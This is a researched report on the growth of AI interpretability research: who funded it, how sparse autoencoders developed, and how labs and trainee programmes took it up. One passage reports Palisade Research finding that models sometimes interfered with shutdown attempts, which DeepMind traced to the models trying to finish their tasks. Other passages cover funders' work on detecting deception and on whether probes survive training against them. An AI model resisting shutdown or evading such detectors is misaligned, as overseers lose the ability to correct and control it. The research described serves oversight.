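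Within model transparency, Open Philanthropy starred only the application of "white-box" methods, which use a model's internals. It wrote that interpretability had so far found few real-world applications and had rarely outperformed black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. It wanted researchers to show that interpretability could help with realistic tasks, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model or finding inputs that make it misbehave.

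In 2025, Open Philanthropy was interested in everything from "useful kludges" to new ways to decompose models. It also invited proposals for detecting harmful behaviour with probes, although Olah's 2021 requirements would have excluded plain probes. It still wanted better ways to find features, but it preferred alternatives to sparse autoencoders, which were by then the most widely studied method.

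Olah had listed designing more transparent networks among his other directions in 2021, but Open Philanthropy now set a high bar for funding it and advised applicants to choose something else if they could.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list leaned towards research areas its evaluators already knew, and it did not claim to have found the most important ones. Familiarity could therefore help an area get onto the list. This gave interpretability, which had received safety grants for several years, an advantage over subjects that no evaluator had studied.

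### Schmidt Sciences and the search for deception

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, opened a call for proposals solely on interpretability in 2026. According to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, an AI-written summary on an effective altruism website, the call offered between $300,000 and $1 million for projects lasting one to three years. Grantees could also get computing resources and help from software engineers.

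Schmidt Sciences described its 2026 call as a pilot programme. The call had a narrow aim: to find new ways to detect deception in language models, to steer models towards truthful answers, and to use these methods in real situations. In 2021, Olah had listed deception among five questions of particular interest, but he also welcomed work that simply made progress on understanding networks. Work of that kind, such as a study of curve detectors, would probably not fit the 2026 call.

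### The UK-led Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. In February 2026, AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced awards to 60 projects and put the total funding at £27 million. AISI had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and asked 101 applicants for full proposals. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

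Only part of the fund was public money. Its backers included Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, as well as the British, Canadian and Australian governments. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* lists the same grant as $7.5 million. At the exchange rate implied by those two figures, the whole fund was worth about $36 million, three times Transformer's estimate of what Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight in 2024.

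Interpretability was one of the project's research areas. AISI began its interpretability agenda with lie detection and recommended that newcomers read about simple probes. It wanted to know whether a detector that works on a weak model also works on a stronger one, and whether it stops working if developers train a model against it. AISI also asked whether researchers can tell an intention to deceive from a mere representation that something is false, a distinction Olah had drawn in 2021.

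The agenda noted the high cost and known faults of sparse autoencoders, and warned that future models might use concepts alien to people. Several studies had changed a model's behaviour by altering its activations, but nobody had shown that this was reliable enough to become a central technique.

The share of the £27 million that went to interpretability is harder to determine because AISI did not divide the money by subject. It described the 60 projects as covering mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, and none of its three featured examples is clearly an interpretability project. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system whose parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect its reasoning. A second team uses economics to study rules and incentives around AI. The third wants to make the results of training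 more predictable. One of its leaders is Surya Ganguli, whom Open Philanthropy had listed under interpretability, so sorting the grants by researcher would misclassify the project.

It can be just as unclear whether an individual award funds interpretability. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen won two years of funding for five researchers to study whether models can tell that they are being tested. AISI's agenda treats this as a possible use of interpretability, since researchers might use a model's activations to detect or suppress its awareness of a test, but they could also study it by comparing the model's behaviour in different situations. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports four Canadian projects within the programme, each with up to $165,000 a year.

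UK AISI favoured areas it thought the safety community underrated and encouraged proposals on problems outside its list, so even if interpretability received a large share of the funding, that would not prove AISI considered it especially important. Long-term support is also uncertain. In February 2026 the government expected a second round that summer, but by August AISI had closed applications and thought a similar programme unlikely that year.

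### What the figures can and cannot show

| Funder | Date | Recipient or programme | Amount | Earmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 2021–2023 | Redwood Research | $25.4 million | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | April 2022 | Awards from the 2021 call | $14.5 million, later $16.6 million | Interpretability was one of four directions |
| Open Philanthropy | 2022–2024 | David Bau's group, after the April 2022 award | $1.8 million | Interpretability |
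| Open Philanthropy | By 2025 | Potts, Geiger's group, Leap Labs, FAR AI and Nanda | $1.9 million | Interpretability, including some teaching |
| Open Philanthropy | January 2025 | Timaeus | $1.6 million | Operating expenses |
| Open Philanthropy | 2025 | Technical AI safety call | About $40 million planned | Model transparency had 7 of 21 areas |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2026 | Interpretability call | $300,000 to $1 million per project | Interpretability, for detecting and reducing deception |
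| UK AISI and partners | February 2026 | Alignment Project | £27 million | Interpretability was one of several areas |

Totaling the interpretability money in the last column would require guesses about nearly every large row. Only $3.7 million of Open Philanthropy's grants in the table were certainly for interpretability, and the April 2022 awards probably added a few million more. The amounts for the 2025 call and the Schmidt Sciences call are what the funders offered, which may differ from what they paid.

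These sums look small next to what Anthropic was already spending on computing in 2021. Philanthropies probably had more influence on who could study interpretability outside the companies. A few hundred thousand dollars can support a university group for two years, particularly if it works on models others have already trained.

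## How did sparse autoencoders set off the wave of 2023 and 2024?

Superposition was the main obstacle to interpreting language models in 2022. Over the next two years, researchers learned to separate many of the overlapping features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), first in very small models and then in Claude and GPT-4. Training small SAEs took little computing power, and scaling them up was a problem AI companies could work on by using more.

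### When features start to share neurons

The theory came first. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out to show that networks can store more features than they have room for. They couldn't show this in a language model, because nobody knows which features it ought to have, so they made up the data. Each input was a list of numbers, one per feature. A feature was absent, with a value of zero, with probability S, and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. A small network had to squeeze the list into fewer numbers and then rebuild it:

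h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features, h is the compressed list, and x′ is the network's reconstruction of x. W is a grid of weights in which each column is the direction in which h stores one feature. Wᵀ is the same grid with rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, as the car neuron did earlier. Training minimised the squared difference between x and x′, with some features counting for more than others.

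The researchers varied the number of features, how rare they were, and how much they differed in importance. In one experiment, the network had to represent five features with two numbers. When the features were common, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. A network without the ReLU step never benefits from storing more than two, however rare the features are.

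The smallest case, with two equally important features and room for one number, shows why. The network can store one feature and drop the other. Or it can store them in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. Sharing works perfectly when only one feature is present, because ReLU removes the negative number that the other would have received. When both are present, they partly cancel out. If each feature is present with probability p and the constants in b are zero, the average squared errors are:

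dropping one feature: p/3

sharing: p²/3

Dropping a feature causes an error every time that feature is present, but sharing causes one only when both features are present. At p = 0.1, sharing has a tenth of the error of dropping. At p = 1, the errors are equal in this simplified version. In practice, the network can also use its constants to fill in an average value for the dropped feature, which makes dropping better when features are common. Elhage and colleagues calculated the errors for their own version of this case and trained networks on it. They found an abrupt switch between the two options in both the calculations and the trained networks, and called it a phase change.

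They also added ReLU to the middle of the network to test when features start to share neurons. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature as long as features were present at least half the time. When features were present between about 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features kept their own neurons, while the next three shared the remaining two. Below about 8%, every neuron responded to several features.

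This fits observations of real networks, where clean and polysemantic neurons often appear in the same layer. It also fits InceptionV1, which has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably rarer. But the researchers had built rarity into their data, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

*Toy Models of Superposition* proposed building models without superposition, working out an ordinary model's feature directions after training, or combining the two approaches. *Zoom In* had already suggested much the same first two options. Working out the directions after training doesn't affect the model's performance, but nobody would know how many features to look for, and a large model might have a thousand times as many features as neurons.

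Anthropic tried the first option and gave up on it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the models still had polysemantic neurons. They explain this with the example of a network with one on/off neuron and four equally likely features, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts the right token after A but otherwise has to split its probability evenly among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A or B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features. The team concluded that changes to a language model's design would not give every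 neuron a single meaning.

### Rewriting activations as a short list of features

That left the second option, finding the directions afterwards. Barez and colleagues trace the mathematics of SAEs back to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, which researchers had used, for example, to model how the brain's visual system represents natural images. By 2021, a group had applied dictionary learning to a language model.

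An SAE works in two steps. The encoder turns a model's activations into feature strengths, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activations from them:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + c)

x′ = W_d f + b

From here on, x is a list of d activations from one place in the language model, such as the numbers a transformer stores for a token.

- f is a list of n feature strengths, and n is usually larger than d.
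- W_e is the encoder's grid of weights, with n rows and d columns.
- W_d is the decoder's grid, with d rows and n columns. Each column is the direction of one feature, and together the columns make up the dictionary.
- b is a list of d constants that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end.
- c is a list of n constants that shift each feature's score up or down before ReLU.
- x′ is the rebuilt list of activations.

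Training adjusts the two grids and the constants to minimise

‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared error between the original and rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much it counts. The language model's weights stay fixed, and researchers don't specify which features the SAE should learn. Afterwards, they try to name each feature by reading the text on which it is active.

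Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, as unit vectors 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* often arranged features in triangles like this. An SAE could use the same three vectors for encoding and decoding, with all its constants at zero. Its score for a feature would then be the sum of the products of matching coordinates in the input and that feature's vector.

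| Features present, at strength 1 | Activations x | Scores before ReLU | Strengths f | Rebuilt x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

The SAE recovers a single feature exactly. With two features present, it identifies both but at half strength, because each lowers the other's score by 0.5. With all three, the vectors cancel out, so no decoder could recover the features from the activations. The method therefore depends on only a few features being present at a time.

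The penalty makes training favor the simpler of two descriptions that rebuild the data equally well. The three vectors add up to zero, so strengths of 2, 1 and 1 rebuild the first row just as well as 1, 0 and 0. The penalty is 4λ for the first description and λ for the second.

Because the penalty applies to the strength of features as well as their number, it also makes the SAE underestimate that strength. If a single feature has strength 1, the total is lowest when the SAE outputs 1 − λ/2, which is 0.9 for λ = 0.2.

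In this example, the SAE already has the right directions. A real SAE has to learn them, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check them against.

### First tests on language models

In December 2022, three months after *Toy Models of Superposition*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, on the AI Alignment Forum. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) cites the report as experimental evidence that an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty can recover the features that generated a set of data. Researchers can check this only when they already know the features, so such a test shows that the method can work, but not that a language model's activations have the structure it needs.

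In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, applied the method to two small public language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. In their main comparison, the dictionary had twice as many features as there were activations, or 1,024 for the smaller model. They had too many features to study by hand, so they used an automated method from OpenAI. One language model reads text on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A language model then uses only that description to predict how active the feature will be on other text. The feature's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity.

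SAE features scored higher on average than the model's own coordinates, random directions, and directions from two older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. The team suggested that SAEs might work less well there, or that the scoring method might be less suited to those layers, since features near the output are often easier to explain by their effects than by the text that activates them.

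The paper also gives scores for the first five features in its dictionary, whose order is arbitrary. The description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so that description was useless. A method's average score can be well above those of the alternatives even when many individual features remain unexplained.

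In a second test, Cunningham and colleagues used sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something, a task earlier researchers had studied in GPT-2 small. They replaced some feature strengths with those from a sentence with a different name, and measured how far the model's predictions moved towards its predictions for that sentence. They needed to change fewer SAE features than principal components to get the same effect. Unlike the automated scores, this test shows that the features affect the model's predictions.

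Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* the following month. It studied an even simpler model, with one layer of attention heads and one layer of 512 neurons, but did so much more thoroughly. The team trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, and mostly studied one with 4,096 features.

For "Towards Monosemanticity" (2023), Anthropic's researchers considered stronger methods of dictionary learning but chose sparse autoencoders (SAEs), partly because SAEs could handle so much data and partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself couldn't use. They also found that some SAE features stopped activating during training, and developed a way to restart them.

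One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron behaved similarly. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. They also trained a second model from a different random starting point, and its SAE had a very similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91.

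The team had picked this feature because it was easy to check. To judge typical features, Adam Jermyn, an author of the paper, made 412 ratings across 162 SAE features and neurons without knowing which were which. The researchers considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he couldn't even guess what the neuron represented. Ratings by one team member are weak evidence for a general claim, but the gap was very large, and automated scores also favored the features.

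An SAE might also find patterns in the text that have nothing to do with how the model works. To check, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. They could make little sense of the features it found, apart from those for single tokens. This supports their view that the original features reflected something the model had learned.

### How many features are there?

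Larger dictionaries produced more specific features, a pattern Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. The SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. The SAE with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. One of the dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

The paper suggested that knowing the correct number of features might matter less than it seemed, since a small dictionary could give a useful summary of a model and a larger one could add detail. This is reasonable for someone exploring a model, but less reassuring for an auditor who wants to list every feature and check that none is dangerous, because there may be no obvious point at which the list is complete. The paper took no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are just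 a convenient description.

Bricken and colleagues said they were least able to answer how much of the model the features explained. One measure compares the model's loss with its normal activations, with the SAE's reconstruction of them, and with the activations set to zero. By this measure, the 4,096 features recovered 79% of the neuron layer's contribution, and the largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. They warned readers to be sceptical of these figures, because each further improvement would probably need more and more features, and not all the existing ones were fully interpretable.

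Anthropic was more confident in its announcement, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*. There, for the first time, it described the next main obstacle to interpreting large models as "engineering rather than science". This was a forecast, since Anthropic had at that point tested its method on a one-layer model.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

Anthropic acted on that forecast by making the scaling of SAEs a major priority for its interpretability team over the next eight months. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company was then selling to customers. The team trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from halfway through the model.

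These numbers overstate how many features the SAEs found. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were "dead", or never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. With these, the SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Some of the features were far more abstract than anything in the one-layer model. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some to images of it, even though the researchers had trained the SAEs only on text. One feature responded both to code with security flaws and to discussions of such flaws. Others concerned lying, seeking power, flattery and biological weapons.

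For a closer check, the researchers picked four features that looked easy to interpret, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 pieces of text matched each feature's proposed meaning. Text that strongly activated a feature matched well, but the bridge feature also activated weakly on other bridges and monuments. The researchers said these four features were not representative, and used automated scores to compare a larger random sample of features with neurons.

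Researchers can also change a feature's strength and see what happens. To set feature i to a strength s, they add a multiple of its direction to the activations:

new x = x + (s − fᵢ)dᵢ

where dᵢ is the column of W_d for that feature. In the experiment that labindex's summary *Scaling Monosemanticity* calls "Golden Gate Claude", Anthropic held the bridge feature at a high value whatever the conversation was about, and the model kept bringing up the bridge. Someone who had never heard of an autoencoder could see that the researchers had found something inside the model and that it affected what the model said.

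This is good evidence that the direction has the effect its label suggests. It doesn't show that the direction is the model's only way of representing the bridge, or that researchers needed an SAE to find it. It also doesn't show that the same method would work for something like deception, where the right behaviour is much harder to specify.

Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the mere existence of features that sounded dangerous. Like Segerie the year before, they distinguished between knowing about lies and telling them. They called the research very preliminary.

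Some readers were less cautious. The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog post also called *Scaling Monosemanticity*, reported "big advances" and wrote that Anthropic had extracted millions of understandable features. The dictionaries had millions of features, but people had examined very few of them closely.

### OpenAI measures what is missing

In June 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) described an SAE with 16 million features that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4's activations from 40 billion tokens. The team included Gabriel Goh, who had worked on circuits with Olah at OpenAI.

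OpenAI's researchers removed the sparsity penalty. Their encoder, TopK, keeps the k features with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. This lets researchers choose how many features are active, and it avoids the penalty's side effect of making every feature look weaker than it is. The team also changed how the SAE was initialized and added a loss term to reactivate dead features, those that had stopped firing. Only 7% of the features in their largest SAE were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's.

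Gao and colleagues also proposed a stricter measure of how much of a model an SAE captures. They replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model could still predict text. The SAE scored 98.2% on the older measure, which compares the resulting loss with the loss when the activations are set to zero. But setting them to zero ruins the model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. In a hypothetical example where the loss is 2 normally and 12 with the activations at zero, an SAE that raises it to 2.18 recovers 98.2% of the difference, even though a rise of 0.18 may represent a great deal of lost ability.

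The researchers therefore estimated how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. It was about 10% of what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. So the activations that the SAE failed to rebuild accounted for much of the improvement OpenAI had got from the other 90%. This makes the 79% and 94.5% in *Towards Monosemanticity* look less impressive, although the comparison is loose because those figures concern a different part of a much smaller model.

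A larger dictionary would help only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error that remains with n features in the dictionary and k active at a time. One part of the error shrinks as n grows, and the other depends only on k. For k = 32 and n = 16 million, the formula gives an error of about 30% of the variation in the activations, and about 20% would remain however large the dictionary became. The researchers suggested that some of this remainder might be noise, or structure that a sum of features can't capture. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

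They were wary of features that only seem interpretable. One feature responded to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "the word 'stop'" would get a high automated score because it covers every case where the feature is active, even though it also covers many where it isn't. This mistake becomes more serious as features become rarer and more specific. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) later raised a more basic doubt about such scores in its title.

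Gao and colleagues had some evidence that larger dictionaries were better in important ways. They collected 61 sets of text labelled by, for example, language or sentiment, and checked whether any single feature matched the labels. Larger dictionaries generally did better on this test and on most of the others. But this test only covers features that people already expect to find, and Olah had wanted interpretability to find unexpected ones.

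### A problem that more computing power could help with

Before SAEs, researchers had to study neurons by hand and had no agreed way to measure progress. An SAE has a loss that a computer can minimise, and the loss falls predictably as researchers use more compute to train it. Templeton and colleagues found that the loss followed a power law, like the curves that had encouraged companies to build ever larger language models. They used this power law to decide how long to train their largest SAE. AI companies already had the hardware and engineers for this work.

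This made the research easier to plan, but the number researchers could improve was only a proxy for what they cared about. Anthropic's team used the training loss as a guide to quality because it had nothing better. Gao and colleagues pointed out that an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly and explain nothing, because it could have a separate entry for each activation.

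A well-defined loss also made it easy to propose improvements. Researchers could change the encoder, train a new SAE and compare its results with those of earlier SAEs. Several variants soon followed, and *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites gated, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, all from 2024 and 2025.

Small SAEs needed very little hardware. Cunningham and colleagues used the same weight matrix for encoding and decoding, so their 1,024-feature dictionary for Pythia-70M had only about 524,000 weights (1,024 × 512). For the experiment on sentences with two people, they trained their dictionaries on about 7 million activations, roughly a thousandth of what Anthropic used for its one-layer model. A student could do research at this scale without permission from an AI company.

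The method also worked on data that had little to do with AI safety. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied it to numerical summaries of astronomy and computer-science papers. The error again followed a power law, and in one series of SAEs trained on the astronomy papers, doubling the number of features cut it by about 8%.

Larger studies were still too expensive for most people outside the companies, but the companies and other researchers shared much of what they had built.

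| Work | Model | Dictionary | What others could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | Pythia-70M and 410M | 1,024 features for the smaller model in the main comparison | Code |
| Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | One-layer model with 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 features | Web pages for browsing features, advice on training |
| Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Up to 34 million features, about 12 million of them active | Web pages for browsing features |
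| Gao and colleagues, June 2024 | GPT-4 and GPT-2 small | Up to 16 million features | Code, SAEs for GPT-2 small, a feature viewer |
| Lieberum and colleagues, August 2024 | Gemma 2, in three sizes | A separate dictionary for each place in the model | SAE weights, a tutorial, an online demonstration |

Sharing the SAEs themselves probably helped outsiders most. Nobody outside Anthropic could train an SAE on Claude, because the company does not release the model's weights. OpenAI kept GPT-4 private too, but it shared SAEs for GPT-2 small, a model anyone could download. In March 2024, Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom announced Neuronpedia, a website meant to speed up research on SAEs.

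Google DeepMind went furthest in making SAEs available to other researchers. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Gemma Scope* that the cost of training a full set of SAEs was holding back research outside industry. They released SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and for some layers of the 27-billion version. Gemma 2 was also free to download, so a university group could study its features without paying to train either the model or the SAEs. The team hoped this would help others do more ambitious safety research. It published standard quality scores for each SAE but did not show that the SAEs made any model safer.

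In 2025, Google extended the idea to its next family of models, Gemma 3, with Gemma Scope 2. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) says Gemma Scope 2 covers models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Anthropic's papers were probably the most prominent of the wave, but the company did not start it alone. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had independently begun testing SAEs in response to *Toy Models of Superposition*. Cunningham and colleagues published first, and none of them listed an affiliation with a large AI company. Hoagy Cunningham was then part of MATS, a training programme partly funded by philanthropic grants, and by May 2024 he was a co-author of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Some version of the wave would therefore probably have happened even without Anthropic's one-layer results. But without the company's computing power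 and access to Claude, researchers would have taken longer to apply SAEs to models that people actually used.

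## How widely did other laboratories, companies and trainees take it up?

In 2023 and 2024, interpretability research spread well beyond Anthropic. OpenAI included it in its main safety plan, Google DeepMind had a team working on it, and it became the largest research subject at MATS, the training programme for alignment researchers. Investors later put far more money into one interpretability start-up than Open Philanthropy had earmarked for the whole subject. Estimates of interpretability's share of alignment research depend heavily on who did the counting and how they defined the categories.

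### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., May 2023) used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Two of the ten authors, Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, had worked on circuits with Olah. Cammarata had the idea of giving GPT-4 this job, which researchers had been doing by hand.

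GPT-4 described each neuron based on text that activated it, then predicted the neuron's activations from that description alone. The description's score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activations.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives the example of a neuron that "fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". Suppose that this neuron also responds to the names of cities, which the description leaves out. With made-up activations, the comparison might look like this:

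| | the | film | star | left | Paris | early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Predicted from the description | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the two rows is 0.78. Without the word "Paris", it would be 1, so an explanation can get a high score just because the text doesn't include the neuron's other meanings.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which announced the study, acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. About 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. GPT-4 also explained neurons less well than people did, and the method worked worse on larger models, where an auditor would need it most.

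A low score could mean that GPT-4 had missed the right explanation or that the neuron had no short explanation. OpenAI found some support for the first possibility, because scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its description, and when a more capable model wrote the explanations. Scores also rose when researchers trained the explained model with a different activation function, which suggests that part of the problem lay in the neurons, but this change doesn't help someone who has to inspect an existing model.

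Other researchers then tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons more strictly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) describes two tests. The first checks whether a neuron activates on all the text that refers to the concept in its explanation, and on no other text. The second changes the neuron's activation to check whether the model uses the neuron to handle that concept. Even the most confident explanations did badly.

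The study's scoring procedure was probably its most lasting contribution. OpenAI released the code and all the explanations, and within months two other groups had adopted similar automated scores in their work on sparse autoencoders.

### The Superalignment plan

Two of the paper's other authors were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who worked on alignment there. In July 2023 they began leading a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a four-year deadline and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

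The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a very large scale. That first system would have to be aligned, and OpenAI divided this problem into three parts. Researchers would develop a way to train the system on tasks that people find hard to judge, check the result, and stress test the whole process. Interpretability belonged to the second part, in which automated tools would search for problematic behaviour and for "problematic internals".

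OpenAI's plan therefore gave interpretability the role Olah had argued for in 2021, finding problems that behavioural tests miss. But OpenAI also planned to use testing for this checking, and checking was only one of the plan's three parts. The four-year deadline and the 20% of computing power applied to the plan as a whole. OpenAI did not say how much of this computing power would go to interpretability, or what interpretability researchers should have achieved by 2027.

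OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after ten months. The following month, the company published some of the team's most ambitious interpretability work in *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024), on the sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. By that December, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) were calling the group behind the neuron study "departed but not forgotten" in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a university class. The joke refers only to the people who wrote one paper, and OpenAI may have had others working on interpretability. Still, a research agenda inside a company can be vulnerable to departures. OpenAI had a named interpretability group in 2020, lost its leader to Anthropic, had another group by 2023, and then lost much of that one too.

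### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind researchers were publishing on mechanistic interpretability by July 2023, and by mid-2024 the company had a team posting its own progress updates. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had earlier worked on transformer circuits at Anthropic and compiled the list of 19 theories of impact.

The team had access to a lot of computing power. Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025 that the sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 alone had taken 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computation as training GPT-3. A university group could not have paid for that. Spending on this scale is better evidence of commitment than a mission statement, although this example covers only one project in one year.

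In the same interview, Nanda said he wanted his team to help the company assess the alarming demonstrations of AI behaviour that researchers elsewhere were publishing, using tools that could establish whether a given case was really dangerous. He thought decision-makers would be more likely to believe the team's warnings if it also said plainly when a demonstration was harmless. Palisade Research, for example, had found that models sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan of DeepMind read the models' written reasoning and found that they were trying to finish the maths problems they had been set. When he told them that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, they stopped resisting.

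Rajamanoharan did this without examining any activations, and Nanda called the result "slightly embarrassing for the fancy mech interp techniques". By then, members of the interpretability team would use whatever method answered the question. The team had started with more ambitious hopes of reverse-engineering models, but has since given them up for what Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, calls a more pragmatic approach.

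DeepMind had a named interpretability team and at least once committed substantial computing power to the work. Its public goals were less definite than Anthropic's, and the team was part of a larger safety group.

### Investors

Goodfire, a start-up founded in 2024, is the clearest case of interpretability attracting commercial investment. Anthropic took part in its $50 million funding round in April 2025. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The second round was about 40 times the $3.7 million in individual Open Philanthropy grants that was definitely earmarked for interpretability, though a start-up also has to spend some of its capital on selling a product.

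Goodfire's pitch was that a company that can see inside a model can find out why it fails and change it more precisely. Almost all the machine-learning researchers Olah interviewed before 2020 had wanted something similar from interpretability, namely guidance on how to improve their models.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, considered what AI companies stood to gain from interpretability research. They thought customers would hardly notice progress, but that good papers would help a company recruit technical staff. A better understanding of models might make it easier to design useful ones, although nobody could say which improvements would result. Regulation could strengthen or weaken companies' incentive to do this research. Several governments were considering rules that would require AI decisions to be explainable, and a company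 that understood its models well would find it easier to comply, but better tools might encourage governments to introduce such rules sooner.

These incentives are fairly weak, and the benefits come slowly, compared with those for training on human feedback, which makes a chatbot more helpful straight away. Delaney and colleagues suggested that the amount of interpretability research might be due more to Anthropic's values and history than to anything companies have in common. Goodfire's funding is some evidence against this, since its investors evidently saw a commercial use for the research. But they invested much later, so their money can't explain why laboratories first took it up.

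### Trainees

MATS pairs people who want to become alignment researchers with experienced mentors for about ten weeks. Interpretability accounted for 44% of its research in the winter of 2023–24. The next largest areas were evaluations and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour (18%) and oversight and control (17%), which covers ways to supervise and restrain AI systems.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Interpretability |
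|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 44% of research |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 40 | 35% planned |
| Winter 2024–25 | About 80 | About 40 | Share deliberately reduced |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | One of five tracks |

The programme's managers thought interpretability's 44% share of the winter cohort was too high. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* lists a move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" among the changes planned for later cohorts. The managers planned to cut interpretability to 35% in the summer of 2024 and raise oversight and control to 27%. But the programme was growing, and if the cohort sizes in MATS's *Winter 2024* and on its page for the summer are right, interpretability had about 28 trainees in the winter and just over 30 in the summer. The number of trainees therefore probably rose slightly, even though interpretability's share fell by a fifth.

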